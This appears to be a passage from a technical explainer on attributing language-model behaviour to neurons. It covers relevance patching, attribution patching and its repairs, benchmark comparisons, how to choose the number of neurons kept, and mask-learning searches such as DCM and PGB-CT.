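RelP (relevance patching) uses the same product as attribution patching but computes the slopes differently in the backward pass. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass credit for the output back through a network while keeping the total constant from layer to layer. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it makes each nonlinear operation linear by holding part of it constant. Arora and colleagues use four rules for Llama.

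RelP's first rule is to treat the divisor used in normalisation as a constant. Before each attention or MLP block, the model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. With the divisor fixed, a neuron's score still includes what it adds to the stream, but not the effect of making the vector longer, which shrinks everything else in it.

Llama's MLP uses a nonlinearity called SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by a gate $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. RelP freezes the gate at its current value, which replaces the curve with a straight line from the origin to the current point. At $z = -2$, the output is −0.238, the curve's true slope is −0.091 and the line's slope is 0.119. If the input moves from −2 to 0, the output rises by 0.238. The line gives this change exactly, while the tangent gives a fall of 0.18.

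The same idea fixes the earlier example. At $v = 2$, $\min(v,1)$ is half of its input, so the frozen slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. But the frozen slope is guaranteed to give the true effect only when the counterfactual value is zero. If the counterfactual value were 1, the true effect would be 0. The ordinary gradient would correctly give 0 and RelP would give 0.5, while integrated gradients is correct for both counterfactual values.

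RelP also freezes the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each position takes from every other. Credit then flows back only through the content that attention moves. This avoids the saturated softmax, but a neuron gets no credit for changing the attention pattern.

The last rule halves the gradient wherever two computed quantities multiply each other, as they do in a gated MLP. Write the product as $gu$, where both factors depend linearly on the same input. Multiplying each factor by its own slope gives

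$$g \cdot \frac{\partial (gu)}{\partial g} + u \cdot \frac{\partial (gu)}{\partial u} = gu + ug = 2gu,$$

which is twice the quantity to be explained. Halving restores the total. Without this rule, credit would double every time it passed back through a gated MLP, so a contribution that runs through ten later MLPs would come out 1,024 times too large compared with one that reaches the output directly. Each factor ends up with half of the product, which is the same split that integrated gradients gives when both move together. RelP therefore also divides a shared effect between the factors that produce it.

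Arora and colleagues used these rules to find the roughly 200 agreement neurons described in the previous section, which had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. They computed the scores with one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten and needed larger sets of neurons. RelP kept its advantage when they hid the counterfactual prompts during selection. They ran the final tests on the unmodified model, so the approximations could affect which neurons RelP selected but could not inflate the results. Rezaei Jafari also found that switching from attribution patching to RelP on GPT-2 Large raised the scores' correlation with actual patching effects from 0.006 to 0.956.

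### Cancellation and AtP*

A neuron can affect the output by several routes, and when their contributions have opposite signs, a moderate error in the gradient estimate for one route can hide the neuron's whole effect. Suppose a neuron adds 3.0 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 2.5 through its influence on later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient estimate is right about the direct part but overestimates the indirect part by 20%, the score is 3.0 − 3.0 = 0.

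In 2024, Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation and the saturated softmax as the two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their improved method, AtP*, includes a fix for each. The softmax fix recomputes the softmax exactly when scoring queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention weights. It doesn't change the scores of MLP neurons.

The AtP* fix for cancellation does apply to neurons. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. If the whole negative contribution in the example comes through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives a score of 3.0, while the other passes still give 0. In a 32-layer model, the average is then about 0.1, which is still low but lifts the neuron off the bottom of the ranking. The averaged score no longer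 estimates the effect, but it indicates which neurons are worth testing directly.

Cancellation can also happen across prompts. A neuron that adds 1 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average score of 0, even if each score is accurate. Averaging absolute values would keep this neuron in the ranking, but would not distinguish neurons that support the right answer from neurons that oppose it.

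### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The *MIB* benchmark compares scoring methods on 12 combinations of task and model. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Its original units are attention heads and whole MLPs, or the connections between them. For each method, evaluators keep a small share of the top-ranked units, patch the rest with counterfactual values and compute faithfulness, then repeat this with increasingly large shares. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of units kept. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because leaving out units that oppose the right answer can produce a larger logit difference than the full model does.

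Arora and colleagues, who developed Matryoshka Attribution, report that it ranked first in 2026 on the official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains a mask over the units rather than scoring them from gradients alone, and it scored the connections between units.

For their own comparison, they re-ran the main gradient methods and extended the benchmark to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, on four agreement and four arithmetic tasks. They also added a measure, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the kept set still favors the right answer. It is averaged over set sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small sets count for much more than they do in CPR. AttnLRP, in the table, is a relative of RelP that lets credit flow through the attention pattern instead of freezing the pattern. The neuron columns are averages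 over the eight tasks.

| Method | Backward passes per pair | CPR, heads and MLPs | CPR, single neurons | Compactness, single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 0.46 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 10 | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 | not tested | not tested |

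Attribution patching is poor for heads and MLPs but competitive for single neurons. The two columns cover different tasks, but the contrast also appears on the same four arithmetic tasks in the same model, where attribution patching scored 0.14 on heads and MLPs, slightly worse than random, and between 1.00 and 1.60 on neurons. This is expected from the Taylor argument, since patching a neuron is a much smaller change. Attribution patching still lagged behind integrated gradients on compactness, mostly on arithmetic, where it averaged 0.34 against 0.52. Integrated gradients are therefore probably worth using for anyone who wants a few hundred neurons rather than a large share of the model.

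Expected gradients matched ten-step integrated gradients with one backward pass per pair instead of ten. Using more than ten steps made little difference on heads and MLPs, where five steps gave 0.82, ten gave 1.30 and thirty gave 1.29.

RelP's score of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with its success on agreement neurons. The frozen attention pattern probably explains part of the gap. Name completion in GPT-2 small depends on heads that direct the attention of other heads, and RelP does not count this effect. It scored 0.25 on that task, the same as a random ranking, and 1.41 after the researchers removed the freeze. But removing the freeze raised the average over all tasks only to 0.85, well below AttnLRP, so something else must be wrong too. The choice of measure also matters. In the earlier paper, Arora and colleagues scored connections in Llama 3.1 by how far faithfulness was from 1, where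 lower is better. RelP and plain attribution patching both averaged 0.08, while the two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16. None of these results concerns single neurons, where RelP did best, and the evidence on single neurons so far comes mainly from agreement.

In the comparison in *Matryoshka Attribution*, AtP* scored within 0.03 of its unrepaired version on all eight combinations of task and model that include both. However, the unrepaired version scored 0.77 on name completion in GPT-2 small, while input times gradient, supposedly the same method, scored 0.25. Ranking one by absolute value and the other by signed value would explain the gap. If an essential MLP gets a large score with the wrong sign, a signed ranking puts it last, while an absolute ranking puts it near the top. Two researchers who both report using attribution patching can therefore select very different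 sets of components.

The benchmark also includes actual patching, one head or MLP at a time. This averaged about 1.15 on heads and MLPs, below the 1.30 of integrated gradients, even though the gradient methods were designed to approximate patching. Restoring one unit at a time in the counterfactual run instead averaged about 0.28, barely better than random.

A likely reason is that the benchmark tests sets of neurons, while single-neuron effects ignore what happens when several neurons change together. Suppose the output measure is $\min(a + b, 1)$ and both neurons go from 0 on the counterfactual prompt to 1 on the original. Patching either neuron alone leaves the measure at 1, so each has a single-neuron effect of 0, but patching both lowers the measure to 0. If both move together from 0 to 1, the slope for each is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so integrated gradients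 gives each a score of 0.5. A method can therefore estimate single-neuron effects less accurately and still choose better sets. A high correlation with patching, such as the 0.956 for RelP, does not by itself show that a method selects well.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter little if different methods chose roughly the same neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this by comparing RelP with a version of integrated gradients that moves the inputs. It covered six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each method, the researchers took the top 10% of units on each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples.

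For heads and MLPs, the two sets of scores on the same example had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings. The overlap between the selected sets, measured as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.23 for heads and MLPs and 0.16 for neurons. If the two sets of neurons are the same size, an overlap of 0.16 means that about 28% of each set also appears in the other.

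For heads and MLPs, changing the method altered the set more than changing the task did. The sets that integrated gradients chose for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Neuron sets for different tasks had almost no neurons in common, apart from those for two closely related question sets, so an overlap of 0.16 between methods on one task suggests that both pick up something about the task. That overlap is also far above chance, because each set contains only a small share of the model's neurons. But the two methods disagree about most of the neurons and draw them from different layers.

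Some of this disagreement may come from one method being worse than the other. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads and MLPs and found that the stronger methods, including expected gradients, AttnLRP and actual patching, gave similar rankings. The weaker gradient methods differed from their own trained ranking mainly on MLPs, and much less on attention heads. These results suggest that a low correlation between RelP and integrated gradients doesn't mean all rankings are arbitrary. But they did not compare rankings of single neurons, so it is unclear whether the stronger methods agree on those too.

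Redundancy could also make two good methods disagree. If either of two groups of neurons can produce the right verb, one method may rank the first group higher while the other ranks the second higher. The sets of neurons they select could then both have high faithfulness but poor completeness.

A single score can therefore support some claims better than others. Researchers can directly test a claim about a set, such as "keeping these 200 neurons preserves subject-verb agreement", whichever method proposed the set. The claim "these are the neurons that handle subject-verb agreement" is much weaker if it rests on one method, because another method might have proposed mostly different neurons. The same goes for any claim about what the selected neurons have in common, such as their type or position in the model.

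Patching the selected neurons one at a time is a check that takes little compute. For 200 neurons and 40 prompt pairs, it takes 8,000 runs with a replaced neuron, far fewer than a full sweep. This would reveal neurons whose scores are too high, but not those that scored near zero by mistake, like the one in the $\min(v,1)$ example, because they were never selected. To look for them, a researcher can score all the neurons again with a method that makes different errors and patch the ones whose scores differ most between the two methods.

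## Cutting the ranking: how many neurons to keep

A scoring method gives each neuron a number. Researchers then sort the neurons by score and keep the top k. The selection depends on both k and how they build the ranking, so two researchers with identical scores and the same k can select different neurons.

### Signed or absolute scores

A neuron with a negative score lowers the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a model has four neurons with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4, their effects simply add up, and the model has no preference when all four are ablated. The full model then prefers the right answer by 0.5. Keeping the top two neurons by signed score gives a preference of 0.8 and a faithfulness of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Keeping the top two by absolute value, 0.5 and −0.4, gives a preference of 0.1 and a faithfulness of 0.2. Adding the next neuron in that ranking, 0.3, raises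 faithfulness to 0.8.

A signed ranking is right for finding the neurons that support an answer. An absolute ranking also finds the neurons that oppose it, which gives a fuller description of what the model does. However, it usually needs a larger k to reach the same faithfulness. Yan and colleagues look for the set with the largest positive effect on the odds, which they interpret as the components that carry a stereotype. Components that push against the stereotype have negative effects, so this objective gives no reason to select them.

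### One ranking or a quota per layer

Five percent of GPT-2 medium's 24,576 output coordinates is about 1,229. A single ranking across the whole model could select all of them from just two of its 24 layers, while an equal quota per layer selects about 51 from each.

A quota therefore fixes how many neurons come from each layer, regardless of their scores. To find out which layers the important neurons come from, one needs a single ranking across all layers, which makes sense only if a score of 0.1 means the same thing in layer 3 as in layer 20. In principle it does, because every score estimates a change in the same output, but a scoring error can grow with the number of layers between the neuron and the output, as it would in RelP without the rule that halves the gradient at each gated MLP. A quota is a reasonable precaution against such errors if the goal is only to get candidates from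 every layer and then patch them.

Pooling also causes trouble when the pool mixes different kinds of components. Yan and colleagues put GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads in one pool with its 24,576 output coordinates, and their search selected almost only output coordinates. Output coordinates made up 98.5% of the pool and also had a much stronger combined effect than the heads. To fix this, they treated each layer's whole MLP as one unit. With that change, a search for ten components in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model returned eight heads and two MLPs.

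Whole MLPs can still crowd out the heads when k is small. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that, for addition, the top 10% of these components by integrated gradients contained an average of 23.7 MLPs and 0.3 heads. The top 20% contained an average of 25.8 MLPs and 21.2 heads, because there were few MLPs left to add. A researcher who looked only at the top 10% might conclude that attention hardly matters for addition, even though heads make up nearly half of the top 20%.

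### Fractions, thresholds and targets

Papers often give the size of a set as a fraction of all candidates, and the terminology can be confusing. Yan and colleagues call this fraction the sparsity level, so in their paper "low sparsity" means that they selected few neurons. In work on pruning neural networks, 90% sparsity usually means the opposite, that 90% of the weights are gone. Converting the fraction to a count avoids the ambiguity, and it also shows how large some of these sets are:

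| Selection | Candidates | Size of the set | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of output coordinates, GPT-2 medium | 24,576 | 1,229 | 51 |
| 5% of activation neurons, GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 4,915 | 205 |
| 10% of activation neurons, Gemma 2 2B | 239,616 | 23,962 | 922 |
| 0.1% of activation neurons, Llama 8B | 458,752 | 459 | 14 |

Instead of fixing k, a researcher can keep every neuron whose score exceeds a threshold. For a single ranking, every threshold corresponds to some k, so the two methods are equivalent. They differ when the researcher selects neurons separately for each prompt. A fixed k keeps the same number of neurons every time, while a threshold keeps few when a handful have most of the credit and many when the credit is spread out.

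Arora and colleagues used a threshold for their question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They took the sum of the five highest next-token logits as the output measure and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of it. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand for their particularly meaningful descriptions. The 257 scores must add up to at least 128% of the output measure. The total can exceed 100% because an early neuron's score includes its effect through later neurons, which also get credit for that effect, and because negative scores elsewhere can offset some of the total. A threshold of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that each neuron is responsible for a separate 0.5% of the output.

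A researcher can also set a target for the behaviour and look for the smallest k that reaches it. This lets the researcher compare models, because the target means the same thing in each one even if the scores have different scales.

### Averaging scores or counting recurrences

Most rankings over a dataset use each neuron's average score, as Arora and colleagues did for their agreement neurons. The alternative is to select neurons for each prompt separately and keep those that recur across prompts.

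Suppose neuron A scores 1.0 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, while neuron B scores 0.08 on every prompt. A has the higher average, 0.1 against 0.08. But if 0.08 is enough to put B in the top 10% on every prompt, a recurrence rule that keeps only neurons in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts will keep B and drop A. Averaging can therefore select a neuron that matters for a few unusual prompts, and a recurrence rule can miss one that is essential for a particular kind of prompt.

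Requiring neurons to recur across prompts also makes the stated fraction misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* required each neuron in its sets to be in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting sets contained an average of 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the model's total. Raising the requirement to three quarters of the prompts made the sets five to ten times smaller. Readers therefore need both cut-offs and the final count to know how selective the procedure was.

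### Eighteen neurons for subject-verb agreement

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used a target to choose k and checked how much their ranking depended on the scoring method. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The behaviour here is again subject-verb agreement, in sentences that begin like "The guard near the doctors". The researchers studied one 1-billion-parameter model and ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model, all from Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from many stages of training.

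They ranked the neurons by RelP scores on 400 sentence pairs and tested the top k on 192 others. Let $G$ be the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in log probability, which is the same as the logit difference. Let $G'$ be its preference for that same verb on the counterfactual prompt. $G_{\text{mean}}$ and $G_{\text{patch}}$ are the preferences after setting the chosen neurons to their means and after patching them with counterfactual values. Then

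$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{patch}}}{G - G'}.$$

Necessity is roughly the reverse of completeness, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures whether changing these neurons alone has the same effect as changing the subject. It differs from faithfulness because the rest of the model stays intact.

Yao and colleagues define $k_{50}$ as the smallest k that reaches the target of 50% on both measures. They tested powers of two and interpolated on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the lower of the two measures is 40% at 16 neurons and 60% at 32, $k_{50}$ is $2^{4.5}$, or about 23.

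At the subject position in the larger model, $k_{50}$ fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at step 143,000, the end of training. Accuracy was already 99.0% at step 2,000 and ended at 94.8%, so the number of neurons needed fell by a factor of 18 with little change in behaviour. The ten smaller models ended with values from 6 to 255, or from 6 to 58 excluding two runs with setbacks in training. Although these ten models share an architecture and a task, a fixed k of 50 would have been several times too large for some and too small for others.

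For the final version of the larger model, Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit by hand. They started from 21 neurons, most of them with high RelP scores and a few found with another method. They removed three neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that made the least difference, which left 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0), and respond much more strongly to plural nouns than to singular ones. The head, in layer 13, carries this information to the last word of the prompt. The other eight neurons act at that word, in layers 14 and 15. Three support the correct verb and five oppose it.

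Together, the 18 neurons and the head have a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Replacing the 18 neurons with all 114,688 at the same positions and in the same ranges of layers raises these only to 83% and 88%. The head alone reaches 67% and 68%, so adding the 18 neurons raises necessity by 11 percentage points and sufficiency by 15. The combined scores are therefore not evidence about the neurons by themselves. The increases don't measure what the neurons could do alone either, because the ten at the subject act largely through the head.

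The comparison also depends on which layers Yao and colleagues allowed. They left out layer 0 because ablating its MLP at the subject damaged the model's predictions much more than ablating the MLP in layer 5. They suggest that layer 0 may create the information about number that the circuit carries forward. The circuit worked about as well on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. But its sufficiency dropped to 42% on prompts with an adverb before the verb, such as "The guard near the doctors often", so some of the 18 neurons may be specific to verbs that directly follow a noun.

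### The top of the ranking and its tail

Yao and colleagues changed their scoring method in three ways and counted how many neurons stayed in the top set. The two larger comparisons use the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons across positions in the final 1-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the scoring method | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the counterfactual value instead of zero | 50 | 944 |
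| Let gradients flow through later MLPs | 42 | 356 |
| Use integrated gradients instead of RelP | 44 | not reported |

Changing the baseline made almost no difference, and the top 50 neurons stayed in the same order. This is somewhat surprising, because a zero baseline can favour neurons that are always active. But many of the important neurons here are close to zero for one grammatical number and strongly active for the other, so the two baselines should give them similar scores.

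The change to the gradients had a much larger effect. When scoring a neuron, Yao and colleagues normally block the gradient at all other MLPs, so the score counts only effects that travel through the residual stream and attention. Suppose neuron A adds 0.1 to the preference for the correct verb by these routes and also switches on neuron B in a later MLP, and B then adds 0.4. B scores 0.4 either way, but A scores 0.1 with the gradient blocked and 0.5 with it flowing. Blocking the gradient leaves out most of A's effect, while letting it flow counts the same 0.4 for both neurons. Yao and colleagues see no unbiased choice between the two. Earlier neurons have more MLPs after them, so the choice could also change which layers the selected neurons come from.

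All 18 neurons in the final circuit rank in the top 35 under each of three methods: blocking the gradient, letting it flow, and using integrated gradients. This is partly by construction for the original ranking, since most of the candidates came from it, so the other two rankings are more informative. The five neurons that oppose the correct verb should have negative scores, so these pooled rankings presumably use absolute values, even though the ranking for $k_{50}$ was signed.

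The top of a ranking should be more stable than its tail. If a neuron scores 0.40 and the cut-off is 0.10, a change of 0.02 in its score won't remove it. But hundreds of neurons may score within 0.02 of the cut-off, and changes of that size can reorder all of them. An overlap of 356 is still far above chance, because two random sets of 1,024 would share fewer than ten neurons, but about two thirds of each set is missing from the other.

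Despite this, both sets work. Together with the attention head, the 1,024 neurons chosen with the gradient blocked have a necessity of 97.6% and a sufficiency of 98.7%, and those chosen without blocking it reach 94.9% on both. The 356 shared neurons may account for nearly all of the effect, or many of the lower-ranked neurons may be able to substitute for one another. Testing the shared neurons on their own would help distinguish these explanations.

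The practical lesson is to name individual neurons only if they are near the top of the ranking, and to avoid drawing strong conclusions from the makeup of the tail unless a second scoring method finds the same makeup. The direct evidence comes from one grammatical task in one small model, and all the rankings used gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found an overlap of 0.16 between the sets of neurons chosen by RelP and integrated gradients, which is consistent with an unstable tail. On the same scale, 356 shared neurons out of 1,024 is an overlap of 0.21. But the paper's sets were large, so its result doesn't show whether the two methods agreed about the top 50.

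Some rankings may not have a distinct top. At the end of training, the 16 highest-ranked neurons provided 52% of the necessity gain and 65% of the sufficiency gain from adding all 1,024 neurons to the attention heads. At step 2,000, they provided only 12% and 18%. A stable top 50 is much less useful when the behaviour depends on hundreds of neurons with similar scores.

### A procedure for choosing k

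The most informative way to choose k is to plot performance against it:

1. Rank the neurons on one set of prompts, and decide on signed or absolute scores, pooling and positions before looking at any results.
2. On held-out prompts, measure faithfulness and completeness for the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the whole model.
3. Find the point after which doubling k barely improves either measure, using a margin fixed in advance.
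4. Report the results at that k, at half of it and at twice it, along with anything else the argument depends on, such as the layer distribution.
5. Measure the final set on a third group of prompts, because the held-out prompts have already influenced the choice of k.

Plotting both the necessity and sufficiency curves for Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model would take about a minute on one graphics card. The model has 131,072 activation neurons, so each curve needs 18 measurements, one for each power of two from 1 to 131,072. Yao and colleagues report that each measurement takes one to two seconds.

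Here is an invented example with a margin of 0.05:

| k | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 800 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Faithfulness flattens at 200 neurons, but completeness keeps improving until 400. The top 200 are enough to produce most of the behaviour, while the next 200 include neurons that can partly produce it when the top 200 are removed. So 200 is a good cutoff for a claim about which neurons are enough, and 400 for a claim about which neurons the model uses.

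The highest point on the faithfulness curve is usually the wrong place to cut the ranking. With a signed ranking, faithfulness can peak above 1, as in the four-neuron example, and it must return to 1 once the set is the whole model. Larger sets can also have smaller effects when a researcher patches the chosen components instead of keeping them. When Yan and colleagues ranked attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B by their individual effects on a gender bias task, patching the top 10% had an average effect of 0.450, and patching the top 40% had an effect of 0.366.

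Reporting results at neighbouring cut-offs shows whether a conclusion depends on the one chosen. Yao and colleagues repeated their analysis with targets of 30% and 70%. The number of neurons still generally fell during training, but with the 70% target it rose again at the end in the 1-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to the model's growing reliance on neurons at the last word, which a count at the subject position leaves out. Small differences in $k_{50}$ mean little, because $k_{50}$ is interpolated between powers of two.

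If the curve never flattens, the behaviour may be spread across much of the model, or the ranking may be poor. Trying another scoring method can help distinguish the two. Even with a good ranking, the best set of 200 neurons may not be the 200 with the highest individual scores.

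## Searching for a set of neurons that act together

The k highest-ranked neurons are the best set of k only if single-neuron effects add up. When they don't, the top k can be a poor set even if every score is exact. Two small cases show how this happens. All effects in them are measured as changes in the logit difference.

### Redundancy and conjunction

In the first case, an early neuron a contributes 0.2 to the logit difference directly. It also drives two later neurons, b1 and b2, which each contribute 0.5. Patching neuron a therefore has an effect of 1.2, while patching b1 or b2 alone has an effect of 0.5. A fourth neuron, c, works independently of the others and has an effect of 0.4.

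With k = 2, top-k selection takes a and one of the b neurons, say b1. But b1 computes its value from a, so patching a already gives b1 its counterfactual value. Patching b1 as well adds nothing, and the pair's joint effect is only 1.2, whereas patching a and c would have given 1.6. The ranking counted the same 0.5 twice, once for a and once for b1. This kind of redundancy is probably common in transformers, because every layer reads what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

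In the second case, two early neurons, d1 and d2, are redundant, so patching either one alone does nothing, but patching both has an effect of 1.0. Two late neurons, e1 and e2, act independently and have an effect of 0.3 each. At k = 2, top-k selection picks the two late neurons, which have a combined effect of 0.6. The early neurons rank last, so top-k selection includes both of them only at k = 4, when it picks all four neurons.

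### Greedy search

A greedy search measures the effects of sets of neurons instead of single neurons. It starts with the neuron with the largest effect, then tries adding each remaining neuron to the set, keeps the one that raises the joint effect most, and repeats.

This solves the first case. After the search picks a, b1 and b2 add nothing and c adds 0.4, so the search picks c. It fails on the second case because d1 and d2 both look useless at the start. The search picks e1, then e2, which is the same set the ranking gives.

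Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible joint effect if the gain from adding a neuron never increases as the set grows and is never negative. The second case breaks the first condition, because d1 adds nothing alone but adds 1.0 once d2 is in the set. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't meet the conditions either, and that many components reduce the joint effect. They still used greedy search on attention heads in GPT-2 small, where patching ten heads was enough to match the effect of patching all 144.

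For neurons they considered it too expensive, and ranked them instead. Choosing $S$ components from $N$ candidates takes

$$\sum_{s=0}^{S-1}(N-s) = NS - \frac{S(S-1)}{2}$$

measurements, each of them a pass over the whole dataset. For 5% of the output coordinates in GPT-2 medium, this is about 29 million measurements. At the 2.5 seconds per measurement that Yan and colleagues' sweep took, the search would last about 2.4 years.

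A researcher can also run the search backwards, starting with every candidate and repeatedly removing the one whose removal matters least. This solves both cases. In the first, removing b1 and then b2 loses nothing, which leaves a and c. In the second, removing a late neuron loses 0.3 and removing an early one loses 1.0, so the early pair remains. But going backwards from the full 24,576 coordinates to 5% of them would take about ten times as many measurements as going forwards. Yao and colleagues could remove neurons one at a time from their agreement circuit because they started with only 21.

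### Learning a mask

A learned mask avoids trying neurons one by one. Each neuron $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that says how far to patch it. In the notation of Yan and colleagues, the neuron's value becomes

$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\, h'_i,$$

where $h'_i$ is its value in the counterfactual run and $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is the value it would now compute from its inputs. Those inputs already include any changes to earlier neurons. At $m_i = 0$ the neuron computes its value as usual, and at $m_i = 1$ the patch is complete. The output now varies smoothly with all the mask values, so one backward pass gives the slope for every neuron at once, and gradient descent can adjust the whole set together.

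The starting point matters. Assume that neurons in the first case respond in proportion to their inputs, and that the joint effect of d1 and d2 is the product of their mask values. The slopes are then:

| Neuron | Single-neuron effect | Slope with every mask value at 0 | Slope with every mask value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| b1 and b2 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.25 each |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
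| d1 and d2 | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| e1 and e2 | 0.3 each | 0.3 each | 0.3 each |

When the search starts from 0, the slopes lead to the same mistakes as the ranking, but when it starts from 0.5, they put the right pair on top in both cases. Half-patching a already produces half of b1's effect, which lowers b1's slope, and half-patching d2 allows d1 to have an effect, which raises d1's slope.

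Integrated gradients would also get both cases right if it moved all the neurons together, because its average slopes in these cases equal the slopes at 0.5. So the two cases are evidence against ranking neurons by their individual effects, but not against every ranking. Learning a mask can improve on integrated gradients because it keeps recomputing the slopes as the set changes.

### Desiderata-based Component Masking

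*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this idea for language models. Later papers call the method Desiderata-based Component Masking, or DCM. A desideratum is a requirement that the chosen set should meet, consisting of an original prompt, an alternate prompt to patch from, and the output that should result.

"Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata" searches for the components of LLaMA-13B that look up the value of a variable in problems such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". Patching these components from a prompt with a different value of x should change the answer to match, so patching from "x = 4" should give 6. Patching them from a prompt with a different operation, such as x − y, should leave the answer at 7, because a component that only looks up x should do the same thing whatever the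 operation. The paper trains a mask over 1,640 components (attention heads and whole MLPs), with a penalty on the number of components patched, then rounds every mask value to 0 or 1.

Training with only the first requirement selected ten MLPs, nine of them in the last third of the model. On held-out problems, patching them changed the answer as intended 93% of the time, but when the operation changed, the model kept its original answer only 11% of the time. Training with both requirements selected nine heads and one MLP, most of them near the middle of the model. These ten components met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. They also worked on multiplication, which was not in the training data. Davies and colleagues suggest that the first set writes the finished answer and the second copies the value of x.

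Both sets have ten members, and the first is better at changing the answer. A mask search can return any set that satisfies its objective, so an objective that rewards only a large change in the output can select neurons from a very different part of the model than the researcher had in mind.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) later used DCM to study how models keep track of which object is where. According to the paper, DCM is preferable to patching components individually because it is much faster and can find components that work together.

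### Penalized Gradient-Based Causal Tracing

Yan and colleagues' method, Penalized Gradient-Based Causal Tracing (PGB-CT), applies a learned mask to tens of thousands of MLP output coordinates. It looks for the set of at most $S$ coordinates with the largest average effect $\ell$ on the odds. Instead of maximising $\ell$ directly, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{1 + \ell(\mathbf{m})} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i).$$

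Since $\ell$ is an odds ratio minus 1, the first term is one divided by the average odds ratio. It is 1 when patching has no effect, 0.5 when the odds double and 0.01 when they rise a hundredfold. Yan and colleagues use this form because $\ell$ itself can grow without limit, which would make the gradients unstable and the penalties hard to set.

The second term increases with the amount of patching, which keeps the set small. The third is largest when a mask value is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1. Together, the penalties have a slope of $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2(1 - 2m_i)$ for each neuron. If $\lambda_2$ is larger than $\lambda_1$, they push a neuron's mask value towards 1 when it is above $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \lambda_1/\lambda_2)$ and towards 0 when it is below. If $\lambda_1$ is larger, they push every mask value towards 0, and only a neuron's effect on the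 odds can keep it in the set. In tests on attention heads, removing the $\lambda_1$ term prevented the search from reaching a small set, and removing the $\lambda_2$ term made the chosen sets worse.

The search runs as follows:

1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Take a small batch of prompts, run the model on the originals and the counterfactuals, then run it again with the mixed values.
3. Compute the objective, update the mask by gradient descent, and cut off any values below 0 or above 1.
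4. After each pass over the dataset, count the neurons with a mask value above 0.5. If there are at most $S$, stop and return them.
5. Otherwise raise $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by a fixed amount and continue, for up to 30 passes on the profession prompts.

Yan and colleagues found that large penalties at the start led to worse results, and the first of the two small cases may explain why. For neurons, they use a learning rate of 0.5 and Adam, a standard version of gradient descent that rescales each gradient by its recent size. With Adam's default settings, the first update moves each value by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. So the first batch sends nearly every mask value from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, depending only on the sign of its gradient. After that, the search works much like the backward search described above. It starts with all the neurons that seemed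 to help, and the growing penalties remove neurons from that set.

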